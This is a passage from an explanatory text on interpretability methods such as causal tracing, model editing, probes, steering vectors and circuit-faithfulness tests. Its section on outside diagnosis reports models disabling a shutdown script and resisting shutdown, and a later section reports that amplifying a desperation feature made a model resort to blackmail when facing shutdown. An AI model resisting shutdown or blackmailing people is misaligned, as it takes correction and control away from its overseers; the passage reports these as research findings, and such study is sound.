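To locate facts they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle". In this example, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring MLPs and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

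tracing effect = (P restored − P with noise) ÷ (P original − P with noise)

To change facts they used ROME, a method that alters the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a new, false answer. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise:

rewrite score = (P after − P before) ÷ (1 − P before)

Across 652 facts, those with larger tracing effects at a layer were generally no easier to rewrite there, so tracing was a poor guide to where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effects raised this only to 94.8%.

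Part of the reason may be that ROME nearly always worked. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little failure for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, with another way of locating facts, and when they erased or strengthened facts instead of replacing them. The link was clearest in an artificial task where the edited model had to give the right answer to a noisy prompt like those used in tracing, but even there tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

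Their suggested explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit to one layer may override what other layers contribute. On this view, tracing can correctly show where information travels when the model runs normally and still be useless for finding where an edit will have the desired effect. The later paper *Specialist Mediators* (2026), which studies models given extra training for particular tasks, also separates the claim that a place influences behaviour from the claim that a change there succeeds.

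Tracing may not find a single location for a fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16 for one wording, layer 12 for another and layer 20 for a third. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that the location tracing finds can depend on how the model handles a particular sentence.

A location is also only part of an explanation. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) replied to Hase and colleagues by asking whether a fuller explanation would help. Earlier studies had found that models recall an athlete's sport in two stages. First, some MLPs look up information about the athlete and add it to the residual stream. Later components then extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Guo and colleagues trained probes to find the layers where the sport first became easy to read, then retrained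 only the MLPs in those layers to give a wrong sport. For comparison, they retrained the same number of weights at locations chosen by causal tracing. They did this in three models with seven to nine billion weights each.

Both kinds of edit changed the answer to the original question. To test whether the old facts were still there, the researchers retrained the edited models on the correct sports of half the athletes and asked about the other half. Models edited where tracing suggested recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information, against about 20% for models edited at the lookup stage. Models edited at the lookup stage were also much more likely to give the new answer to multiple-choice questions, a format not used in the editing. The relearning test was informative in only one of the tasks, because in the others the facts were either too easy or too hard to relearn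 regardless of the edit. Still, the results suggest that edits guided by tracing mostly changed how the models reported a fact. Guo and colleagues had better control when they knew what the components do than when they knew only that the components affect the answer.

Sometimes the missing knowledge concerns how a model produces its answer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compares ordinary language models with models that fill in blanks throughout a text over several passes. The best place to edit was similar in both, and it partly overlapped with the place that tracing found. One-token answers were easy to change in both kinds of model, but with longer answers, editing failed far more often in the models that fill in blanks. Park and Jo had calculated each edit for an entirely blank answer, although these models also pass through stages at which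 part of the answer is filled in. They recovered most of the lost performance by including those stages in the calculation, without having to change where they edited.

Inferring where a model represents something from a successful edit is equally risky. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) repeated an experiment that had used probes to find 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, that seemed to represent whether a statement was true. Steering those heads made the model's answers more truthful, and steering 16 random heads did much less. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit at each set of heads, the random heads did just as well, so the original difference doesn't show that the heads found by the probes are special.

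They then tested 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. Editing any one of five of these heads made the model about as truthful as retraining all its attention layers did, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy. An edit this well optimised can apparently make a head supply something it never supplied before. The study covers one behaviour in one model, but a single case is enough to show that a successful edit does not establish where a behaviour normally comes from.

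### Information that a probe can read

A probe can predict well from information that the network never uses. For example, a probe may predict the length of a film review from the activations of a network that judges reviews, even if removing that information would not change any of the network's judgements.

Real cases are harder to interpret, because a network may not use some information at one layer but use it later. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, gave a small Google model, Gemma-2-2B, prompts such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday". From the activations at layer 5 of 26, a probe could recover the right next word more than 90% of the time. Applying the model's own final output step to the activations never produced the right word before layer 18, and steering at the middle layer had no effect. Billa interprets this to mean that the information is present early,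 in a form that the output step cannot yet use. But the probe was itself a small neural network, so its high accuracy doesn't show whether it read an answer that the model had already computed or learned to work out "Thursday" from the other days.

Nanda's team predicted that probes built from a handful of SAE features with sensible labels would work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar kinds of input, but they mostly didn't. The team's reasoning was that an ordinary probe may use any pattern in the activations, including accidents of the training examples, while a probe limited to a few features people can interpret should have less opportunity to do so. SAEs also gave poor results when the team used them to remove knowledge from a model. There are exceptions, such as a study in which SAEs seemed better for detecting personal information, although they did worse when the researchers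 used only English text.

Nanda concludes that SAEs are good at suggesting hypotheses researchers would not have thought of, but that simple probes and steering vectors beat them when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. A probe's accuracy on new inputs measures prediction, and a set of features could faithfully describe part of a network yet leave out information that helps a classifier, so these results do not prove that SAE features are unreal. But the team had expected readable features to bring a practical advantage, and the results are evidence against that.

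### A diagnosis from outside the network

Nanda's team has also explained a worrying behaviour without examining any activations. In the scenario they studied, a model solves a series of maths problems at a computer's command line. It learns that if it asks for the next problem, the computer will shut it down before it can finish the series. Some models find and disable the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

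Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's large models, did not always allow itself to be shut down while it was working on a set of problems. This might be a sign that the model acts to preserve itself, but researchers wanted to know whether there was a harmless explanation. Methods that look inside such a model take a lot of resources, so they began by reading the reasoning it wrote before acting. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. After the researchers changed the prompt to make clear that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

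The second step, changing the instructions, matters because a model's written reasoning may not match the computation that produces its actions. By making this change, the researchers tested a prediction. They found something the behaviour depended on and could say what would happen if it were different. This is a kind of understanding, but it concerns how the whole model responds to a conflict in its instructions. We still don't know which parts of the network represent the conflict or how they resolve it.

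A model with a weak tendency to keep itself running, which gave way to any clear order, would also comply with the new prompt. A scenario with no unfinished task would help to distinguish the two explanations, because a model that still resisted shutdown could not be trying to finish its work. The diagnosis also does not apply to every model. Palisade, a research organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

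*EIS II*, an essay from a series on interpretability for engineers, uses a parable to argue that such outside methods deserve the same standing as studies of mechanisms. In 2015 a Google image classifier labelled some photographs of black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice studies the network in great detail and publishes a mechanism supported by five types of evidence, but when another researcher edits the network based on her findings, it starts to label many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contain very few black people, suggests adding more, and mostly fixes the problem.

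The parable is a good argument for trying simple remedies, but it doesn't show correct understanding failing to help, because Alice's account was wrong in some way. Bob also has an explanation, since he knows why training produced the fault, though he can't say how the finished network produces it. Google's real remedy required less understanding than Alice's or Bob's. According to a reader's comment on the essay, as late as 2018 the company had just stopped the classifier from labelling anything as a gorilla.

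### Why steering works in some cases and not others

Steering works better for some behaviours than for others, and even a vector that has the desired effect on average may have no effect on some prompts and the opposite effect on others. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for the cause using 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2.

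The steering vector is the average difference in activations between paired training examples, one showing the behaviour and one not. Braun measured how closely each pair's difference pointed in the same direction as the vector. Steering was more reliable for behaviours where the directions agreed, and where the activations of the two kinds of example were well separated along the vector. Both results make sense if steering fails when no single direction represents the behaviour well. But Braun also made vectors for the same behaviour from seven styles of prompt. These pointed in noticeably different directions and worked about equally well, so a vector that works need not be the only direction the model has for that behaviour.

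Billa explains part of the pattern by following the added vector to the output. Let *C* stand for the model's final output step, *h* for the activations and *d* for the steering vector. If *C* is roughly linear, then

*C*(*h* + *d*) ≈ *C*(*h*) + *C*(*d*)

The effect of steering therefore depends on *C*(*d*), the words the vector itself favours when it goes through the output step. Billa estimated how well a concept lines up with the output by applying *C* to each layer's activations and counting how often the right word came top. Across 24 tasks with two possible answers each, the best score at any layer predicted how strongly steering could change the answer, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. Steering towards a particular continent raised the probability of that answer by 0.77 in one model, while steering towards odd or even numbers typically changed the answer's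 probability by less than 0.01.

This improves on trial and error, and it comes with an explanation. But it covers only one-token answers, in tasks built to resemble one another. Across five tasks that were less alike, the correlation was only 0.18, which could easily be chance. It is also hard to see how to apply the measure to a vector like the one for fictional scenarios in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which changed a long series of actions for which there was no single right word.

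To predict effects like that, one has to know what the rest of the network does with the vector. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) describes two features, found with a relative of the SAE, that both become active when someone asks a Claude model for the colour of grass. Researchers would normally label both "green", because both respond to text about green things and directly favour words for green. Turning down one of them changes the answer from green to red, while turning down the other has no effect.

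The two features differ in which later features they connect to. The researchers ranked these connections by the weights between the features, adjusted for how often the features are active together. The feature that changes the answer connects to others for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The other connects to features for web colour codes. This suggested that the second feature would matter if someone asked for the code for green, and turning it down did change the answer to that question from 00FF00, the code for green, to 0000FF, the code for blue. The second feature had also been active on the question about grass without contributing to the answer, so anyone who relied on activity alone would have been misled.

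To see whether this held more generally, Goel and colleagues assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to be the one. The score is

(rank given to the correct feature − 1) ÷ (number of features − 1)

so 0 is perfect and random guessing would average 0.5.

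| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it directly favours | 0.446 |
| Text that activates it most, plus its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the usual descriptions, the ranking was barely better than guessing, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses labels to choose which features to steer or monitor. Adding the connections helped, but the best score is still closer to chance than to a perfect score, and ten groups is a small sample. The researchers present the work as preliminary.

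They also tried the method on a scenario in which a model discovers that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. It was also the only one that made the model resort to blackmail when the researchers turned it up. The connections were enough to identify the right feature, but they do not explain how a stronger signal for desperation leads the model to choose blackmail over, say, pleading not to be shut down.

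## Testing a circuit: faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A proposed circuit is a more ambitious claim than a steering vector, because it specifies which parts of a network produce a behaviour. Readers may find the claim convincing even if the network works in some other way. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's real reasoning. In their example, a system explains its decisions using an extra component trained on explanations written by people. The component learns to write what people find reasonable, but nothing guarantees that its text matches the computation behind the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that when an explanation has legal consequences, one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the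 worst case.

A follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model's prediction was correct. Asking readers whether a circuit makes sense therefore does not test it. Researchers instead ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the circuit can still do the task.

### The three criteria

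*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed three criteria for a circuit. Let *M* be the whole model and *C* the circuit. *F*(*M*) is the model's average score on the task, and *F*(*C*) is the score after ablating everything outside the circuit. *M* ∖ *K* is the model without a set of components *K*.

A circuit is **faithful** if it performs about as well as the whole model, so that this difference is small:

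|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|

An unfaithful circuit usually fails at the task when it runs alone. It can also score much higher than the full model, which suggests that the researcher has left out parts that lower the score.

A circuit is **complete** if it also behaves like the model when both lose the same components. For every set *K* of components in the circuit, this difference should be small:

|*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)|

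If researchers remove the same components from an incomplete circuit and from the full model, the circuit typically fails at the task while the model still performs it, because the model has other components that can do the same job.

A circuit is **minimal** if it has no irrelevant components. For each component *v*, there should be some set *K* of the others such that removing *v* as well as *K* makes a large difference:

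|*F*(*C* ∖ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* ∖ *K*)|

A circuit that fails the minimality test contains unnecessary components. Without this test, researchers could offer the entire network as the circuit, because the entire network is always faithful and complete.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the criteria with a model that contains two identical subcircuits, A and B, either of which can do the task alone. A circuit consisting only of A is faithful. But it is incomplete, because when *K* is the whole of A, removing *K* leaves nothing of the circuit, while the full model can still do the task using B. The circuit that contains both A and B passes all three tests. It is minimal because removing a component of A destroys the behaviour when *K* is B, even though it has no effect while B is intact, and minimality requires only one *K* for which removing the component matters.

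Faithfulness, completeness and minimality don't test what each component does. A circuit could meet all three criteria even if researchers had mislabelled every part, so they need separate experiments to establish which operations the parts perform.

### How GPT-2 small picks a name

Wang and colleagues tested the criteria on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They called this task indirect object identification, or IOI, and generated examples from 15 sentence templates. They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Across 100,000 examples, the average difference was 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

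One simple way to do the task is to find all the names so far, discard any that appear twice and output the one left. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that carry out roughly this procedure.

| Type of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
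| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", use that information to send the same signal |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end of the sentence, pass on the signal so that the name movers attend less to "John" |
| Name-mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | Mostly take over copying if the name movers are missing |

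The researchers found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component sends directly to another. They checked the heads' roles with further experiments, such as calculating what a name mover would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

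Another experiment examined what information the S-inhibition heads pass on. The researchers replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences to reverse the information about the repeated name's position, its identity, or both. Reversing position alone lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the wrong name had a higher logit than the correct one. Reversing identity alone lowered it only to 1.77, and reversing both lowered it to −3.16. The heads therefore carry both kinds of information, but position has more influence.

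To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all the other heads with their averages over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but preserves the grammar. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness was harder to establish. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, far too many to test, so the researchers tried random subsets, whole types of head, and subsets chosen by a search algorithm to maximize the difference between the circuit and the model. The first two kinds of subset gave only small differences, but the third gave differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire score. One of the subsets found by the search contained two name movers, two induction heads and a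 previous-token head. The researchers could not work out what the circuit was missing.

In the minimality test, removing each head changed the score by at least 1% of the model's score for some choice of *K*. Removing one S-inhibition head when the other three were already gone lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. For the two weakest backup heads, it fell only from 0.45 to 0.41. The 1% threshold rules out useless heads but lets in some that barely matter.

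A simpler circuit shows why faithfulness is not enough. It had half as many heads as the fuller circuit, with no backup or negative heads, yet its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's. It would have beaten the fuller circuit if faithfulness were the only test. The effects of the omitted heads probably partly cancelled out, since negative heads lower the logit difference and most of the others raise it. Testing random subsets of the circuit's heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

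Wang and colleagues also used their account to design inputs that would cause errors. If the model discards repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make it answer wrongly more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding one about John lowered it to 0.4%. The researchers admit that somebody could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

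Several things remained unexplained, including why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. The largest gap was in the role of the MLPs, which the researchers left running when they tested the circuit. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model prefer the wrong name. The 26 heads are therefore only part of the mechanism, and nobody had established what the MLPs contribute.

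### When other components compensate

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. To check that they had not missed any name movers, they ablated all three at once and expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to copy the name, and the negative heads had become less negative. One of them had switched to supporting the right answer. Researchers call this compensation self-repair.

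Self-repair makes ablation an unreliable test of whether a component is necessary, because what it measures is

drop in score = contribution of the removed component − compensation by others

Suppose that a head contributes 3.0 of a total score of 3.5, and that other heads contribute an extra 2.8 when a researcher removes it. The score falls by only 0.2, so the researcher might conclude that the head is unimportant, even though it contributes most of the score in a normal run. It is safer to conclude from a large drop that a head is important, but the drop does not show what the head does.

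Path patching avoids the problem for direct effects. The researcher changes what one head sends to the output while holding every other head at its original activations, so the other heads cannot compensate. Wang and colleagues could therefore see that the name movers mattered before they knew about the backups. The completeness test also exposes self-repair. If the circuit omits the backups and *K* is the set of name movers, removing *K* from both the circuit and the model makes only the circuit fail.

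It is less clear whether the backup heads belong in the explanation. They do little to produce the answer in a normal run, so an account of a normal run could nearly leave them out. But an explanation must include them to answer what-if questions about damage to the network. They also make a head-level description of GPT-2 small non-modular in Woodward's sense, because removing one head changes what others do.

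Wang and colleagues suggest that self-repair may come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. They did not test this idea, and they left open to what extent similar effects occur in other tasks.

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Researchers often correct a faithfulness score for how well the network does when they ablate everything, circuit included:

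normalised faithfulness = (circuit − ablated baseline) ÷ (full model − ablated baseline)

Suppose the full model scores 4.0 on some task, the circuit alone scores 3.6, and the baseline is 0.4. Normalised faithfulness is (3.6 − 0.4) ÷ (4.0 − 0.4), or 0.89. Now suppose another researcher ablates the same components by a method that leaves more useful information in place. The baseline rises to 2.0, and the circuit, which now receives different values from the rest of the network, scores 3.0. Faithfulness is (3.0 − 2.0) ÷ (4.0 − 2.0), or 0.5. The network and the circuit are the same in both cases, but one researcher would report that the circuit explains nearly all of the behaviour and the other that it explains half. The 87% for the name circuit is the circuit's score divided by the full model's, with no baseline subtracted. Calculated that way, the two scores here would be 90% and 75%.

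*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports faithfulness scores far from 1 for circuits that handle ambiguous sentences. A circuit in one small model scored 3.48 because it favored its answer far more strongly than the full model did. A circuit in another model scored 0.07, a sign that it was missing many features.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that a researcher has to make:

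- the size of the components, such as whole heads or single neurons
- whether to ablate a component's output everywhere (a node), only where one particular later component receives it (an edge), or along a complete path through the network
- the replacement value, which may be zero, an average, noise or an activation from another input
- whether to ablate at every position in the text or only at some
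- whether to damage a normal run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything else

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. They then varied the choices for the name circuit. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised its score substantially. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages lowered it, and so did ablating at every position. The original researchers had described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, so the fairest test would ablate the edges outside that set and take position into account. In that test, the median score was well over 100%.

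Even the order of the arithmetic affects the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.0 ÷ 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average about 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores from the other order. On some prompts the circuit's score was tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and the original explanation doesn't account for the variation.

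A circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays was even more sensitive to the ablation method. When Miller and colleagues replaced the rest of the network's activations with those from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the circuit never chose the right sport. It did much better when they used average activations instead. The first method removed information and also added information that pointed to the wrong answer. The study that proposed this circuit aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have the whole circuit, so this failure does not refute the study.

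Miller and colleagues argue that no choice of ablation is correct in general, because the ablation partly defines the task. They show this with a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input of a given length. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the connection. Replacing activations with those from another input preserves it, so the circuit doesn't need the connection. Earlier researchers had judged three automatic circuit-finding methods against the circuit that includes the connection, although the methods used the second kind of ablation. When Miller and colleagues instead judged them against the circuit without it, and adapted two of the methods to ablate connections, all three recovered that circuit perfectly.

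The same applies to the name circuit. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose between names. A researcher who also wants to explain why GPT-2 outputs a name at all should use zero ablation and expect a larger circuit. A faithfulness score is therefore close to meaningless unless it is reported with the ablation method used.

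### Statistical tests of a circuit

The criteria do not specify how high a score has to be, so whether 87% is enough is a matter of judgement. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) replaced such judgements with three statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*.

Their test of equivalence compares the circuit and the model on one example at a time. Each should do better than the other about equally often, so the circuit passes unless there is good evidence that

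|P(circuit scores higher than model) − ½| ≥ 0.1

In the independence test, the researcher removes the circuit and checks whether the rest of the model still does better on the examples where the full model does better. If it does, the remainder must contain some information relevant to the task, and the circuit fails.

To test minimality, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit, which they assumed were useless, and measured the effect of removing one of the new edges. They count an edge in the original circuit as unnecessary if there is good evidence that removing it does not have a larger effect than removing 90% of the random ones.

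They applied the tests to two circuits in compiled transformers and four that researchers had found in trained models. One of the four completes phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, and another predicts variable names in code documentation.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
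| Induction (small model) | fail | pass | pass |
| Code documentation (small model) | fail | fail | pass |
| Names (GPT-2 small) | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year (GPT-2 small) | fail | fail | fail |

The equivalence test counts how often a circuit falls short of the model but ignores by how much, so a circuit that scores slightly lower on every example fails completely. Failing the test therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the circuit is much worse than the model. Passing the first two tests is also only weak evidence that a circuit is good, because it means only that the tests did not detect a problem. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

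The minimality results are more useful. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the name circuit and about half of those in the circuit for years with little effect on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues had found that every head in the name circuit made some difference, but their threshold was low and they could choose the most favourable *K* for each head.

The two circuits in GPT-2 small were still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, which is evidence that they are not arbitrary. But when the researchers ablated by replacing activations with ones from altered prompts, removing either circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model, which casts doubt on simple removal as a test. The effect disappeared with zero ablation, so it was a product of the ablation method.

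### Networks trained to have small circuits

The name circuit took great effort to find and still failed strict tests, perhaps because ordinary transformers spread each computation over many components. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights were zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

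Gao and colleagues trained the models to predict Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target level of performance. Circuits in the sparse models had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code about equally well.

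The string circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to describe in full. The first MLP computes two signals at the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the copied signal determines the type of closing mark. The parts of even this small circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they may have other uses.

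Gao and colleagues ablated everything outside a circuit by replacing each activation with its average over all the training data. This is stricter than the method of Wang and colleagues, who averaged over sentences of the same form and so preserved whatever those sentences had in common. In one of the Python tasks, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so patching between them would never reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name, but replacing activations with their training-data averages does. Gao and colleagues also found that removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

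They still do not regard the circuits as fully faithful. A stricter test replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with the varying values it takes on other inputs, instead of a constant average. In early experiments, this test was much harder for the circuits to pass. It is part of causal scrubbing, which also tests the researcher's claims about what each component represents.

The researchers also worked out how a model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and another detects a list inside a list when that average is high enough. If this explanation is right, a very long list should lower the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. Both the full sparse model and ordinary models of similar ability made this error.

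These models are new, whereas researchers usually want to understand a network that already exists. Finding small circuits in a network built to have them doesn't show that ordinary networks contain them too. Both kinds of model do worse on long lists, which suggests that they solve the problem in a similar way, but different mechanisms could fail on the same inputs. Developers can't simply switch to sparse models either, because these need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

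As a partial answer, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other type. A second experiment had a weaker effect. Both results are preliminary and, like successful steering, are weak evidence about how the ordinary model normally does the task.

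Small circuits can also be hard to understand. Gao and colleagues interpreted only three by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be interpreted individually. It also points out that one weight may belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each, so its role in one task may not be its only role.

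### Stable circuits and conflicting criteria

If a circuit is the real mechanism behind a behaviour, replacing a few of the examples used to find it should not change the circuit. In practice the circuit often changes, and researchers have found markedly different ones after only paraphrasing the prompts. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a guarantee against this. They delete a random selection of the examples, run any existing method for finding circuits on the rest, and repeat this many times. They include a component in the circuit if it appears in more than a fraction *τ* of the runs, exclude it if it is absent from more than *τ*, and otherwise make no decision.

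With high confidence, the decisions it does make would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to *r* examples, where

*r* = log(1.5 − *τ*) ÷ log *p*, rounded down

and *p* is the probability of deleting each example. If *p* and *τ* are both 0.9, for instance, *r* is 4. A high *p* widens the guarantee because any altered examples are then likely to be among those deleted, in which case the method sees the same data as before.

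Leaving out the undecided components also made circuits smaller. In an image classifier, the circuit for crocodiles kept a neuron for teeth and dropped one for birds, which had presumably been included because of the photographs used. In GPT-2 small, circuits for names and years needed up to 80% fewer edges for the same or better accuracy. Across all the experiments, including those on unfamiliar kinds of image, accuracy rose by up to 56%.

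The guarantee rules out circuits that depend on a few examples, but a stable circuit is not necessarily faithful. A method that always selected the same irrelevant heads would receive a perfect certificate. Researchers still have to test whether the stable circuit accounts for the model's behavior.

They also have to decide what counts as faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, researchers rely on stand-ins that rest on different assumptions and may reach different conclusions. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that some common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They study explanations that pick out the important words in an input, not circuits, but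 two of their criteria closely resemble the two ways of ablating a circuit. Let *s* be the probability that the model gives to its answer:

sufficiency = *s*(whole input) − *s*(chosen words only)

comprehensiveness = *s*(whole input) − *s*(input without the chosen words)

A good explanation has a low sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score. Suppose that *s* is 0.90 for the whole input. With only the words from explanation A, *s* is 0.88, and without them it is 0.80. For explanation B, *s* is 0.60 with only its words and 0.30 without them. A is better on sufficiency (0.02 against 0.30), while B is better on comprehensiveness (0.60 against 0.10). Words outside A can evidently support the answer almost as well, much as backup heads can replace name movers.

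Shanklin and colleagues think that none of the criteria has to be wrong, because "faithful" does not specify which comparisons to make, what result counts in the explanation's favour, or how to combine the results. People have to justify those choices by what they want the explanation for. For example, someone who hopes to disable a dangerous behaviour needs to know that the behaviour stops when the circuit is removed, so a circuit with undiscovered backups is useless to them, however well it performs alone. Someone who wants to know how the model normally produces the behaviour could accept the same circuit.

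## Testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm

Finding a circuit shows which parts of a network produce a behaviour, but not what those parts compute. For the name circuit in GPT-2 small, researchers found the parts first and worked out their roles afterwards. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes the opposite strategy, "what-then-where", in which the researcher proposes a whole algorithm and then searches the activations for its variables.

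This strategy is based on causal abstraction, a theory that defines when a simple system of causes and effects correctly summarises a complicated one. Researchers have also applied the theory to weather patterns and human brains. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) recommends it for neural networks as a guard against "just-so" stories, which have nothing to do with a model's internal workings.

### Swapping one variable

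Suppose that a network adds three numbers, and a researcher proposes that it does so in two steps:

S = a + b

output = S + c

To test this, the researcher has to say which activations hold S. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, call such a proposal an alignment. It assigns a set of activations to each variable in the algorithm, along with a function τ that translates the activations into a value of that variable. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every input *x* and every intervention *i*,

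τ(state of the network on *x* after *i*) = state of the algorithm on τ(*x*) after τ(*i*)

If the network carries out the algorithm, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then making the matching change to the algorithm.

Nobody can try every intervention, so researchers usually use values that the network produces on other inputs. This is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching where the proposed algorithm predicts the resulting output. For example, the base input might be (1, 2, 3), for which S is 3 and the output is 6, and the source input might be (4, 5, 6), for which S is 9. The researcher runs the network on the base input but replaces the activations assigned to S with those from the source run. If the proposal is right, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.

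A wrong output can also be informative. An output of 6 suggests that the swapped activations play no part in the sum, and 15 suggests that they already contain the total of all three numbers. But this example can't show which two numbers the network adds first, because every number in the source is 3 higher than its counterpart in the base. A network that first adds b and c would also give 12 if the researcher swapped that sum (1 + 11). A source of (2, 4, 7) separates the cases, since the output is 9 if the activations carry a and b, 11 if they carry a and c, and 12 if they carry b and c.

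Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that come out as predicted:

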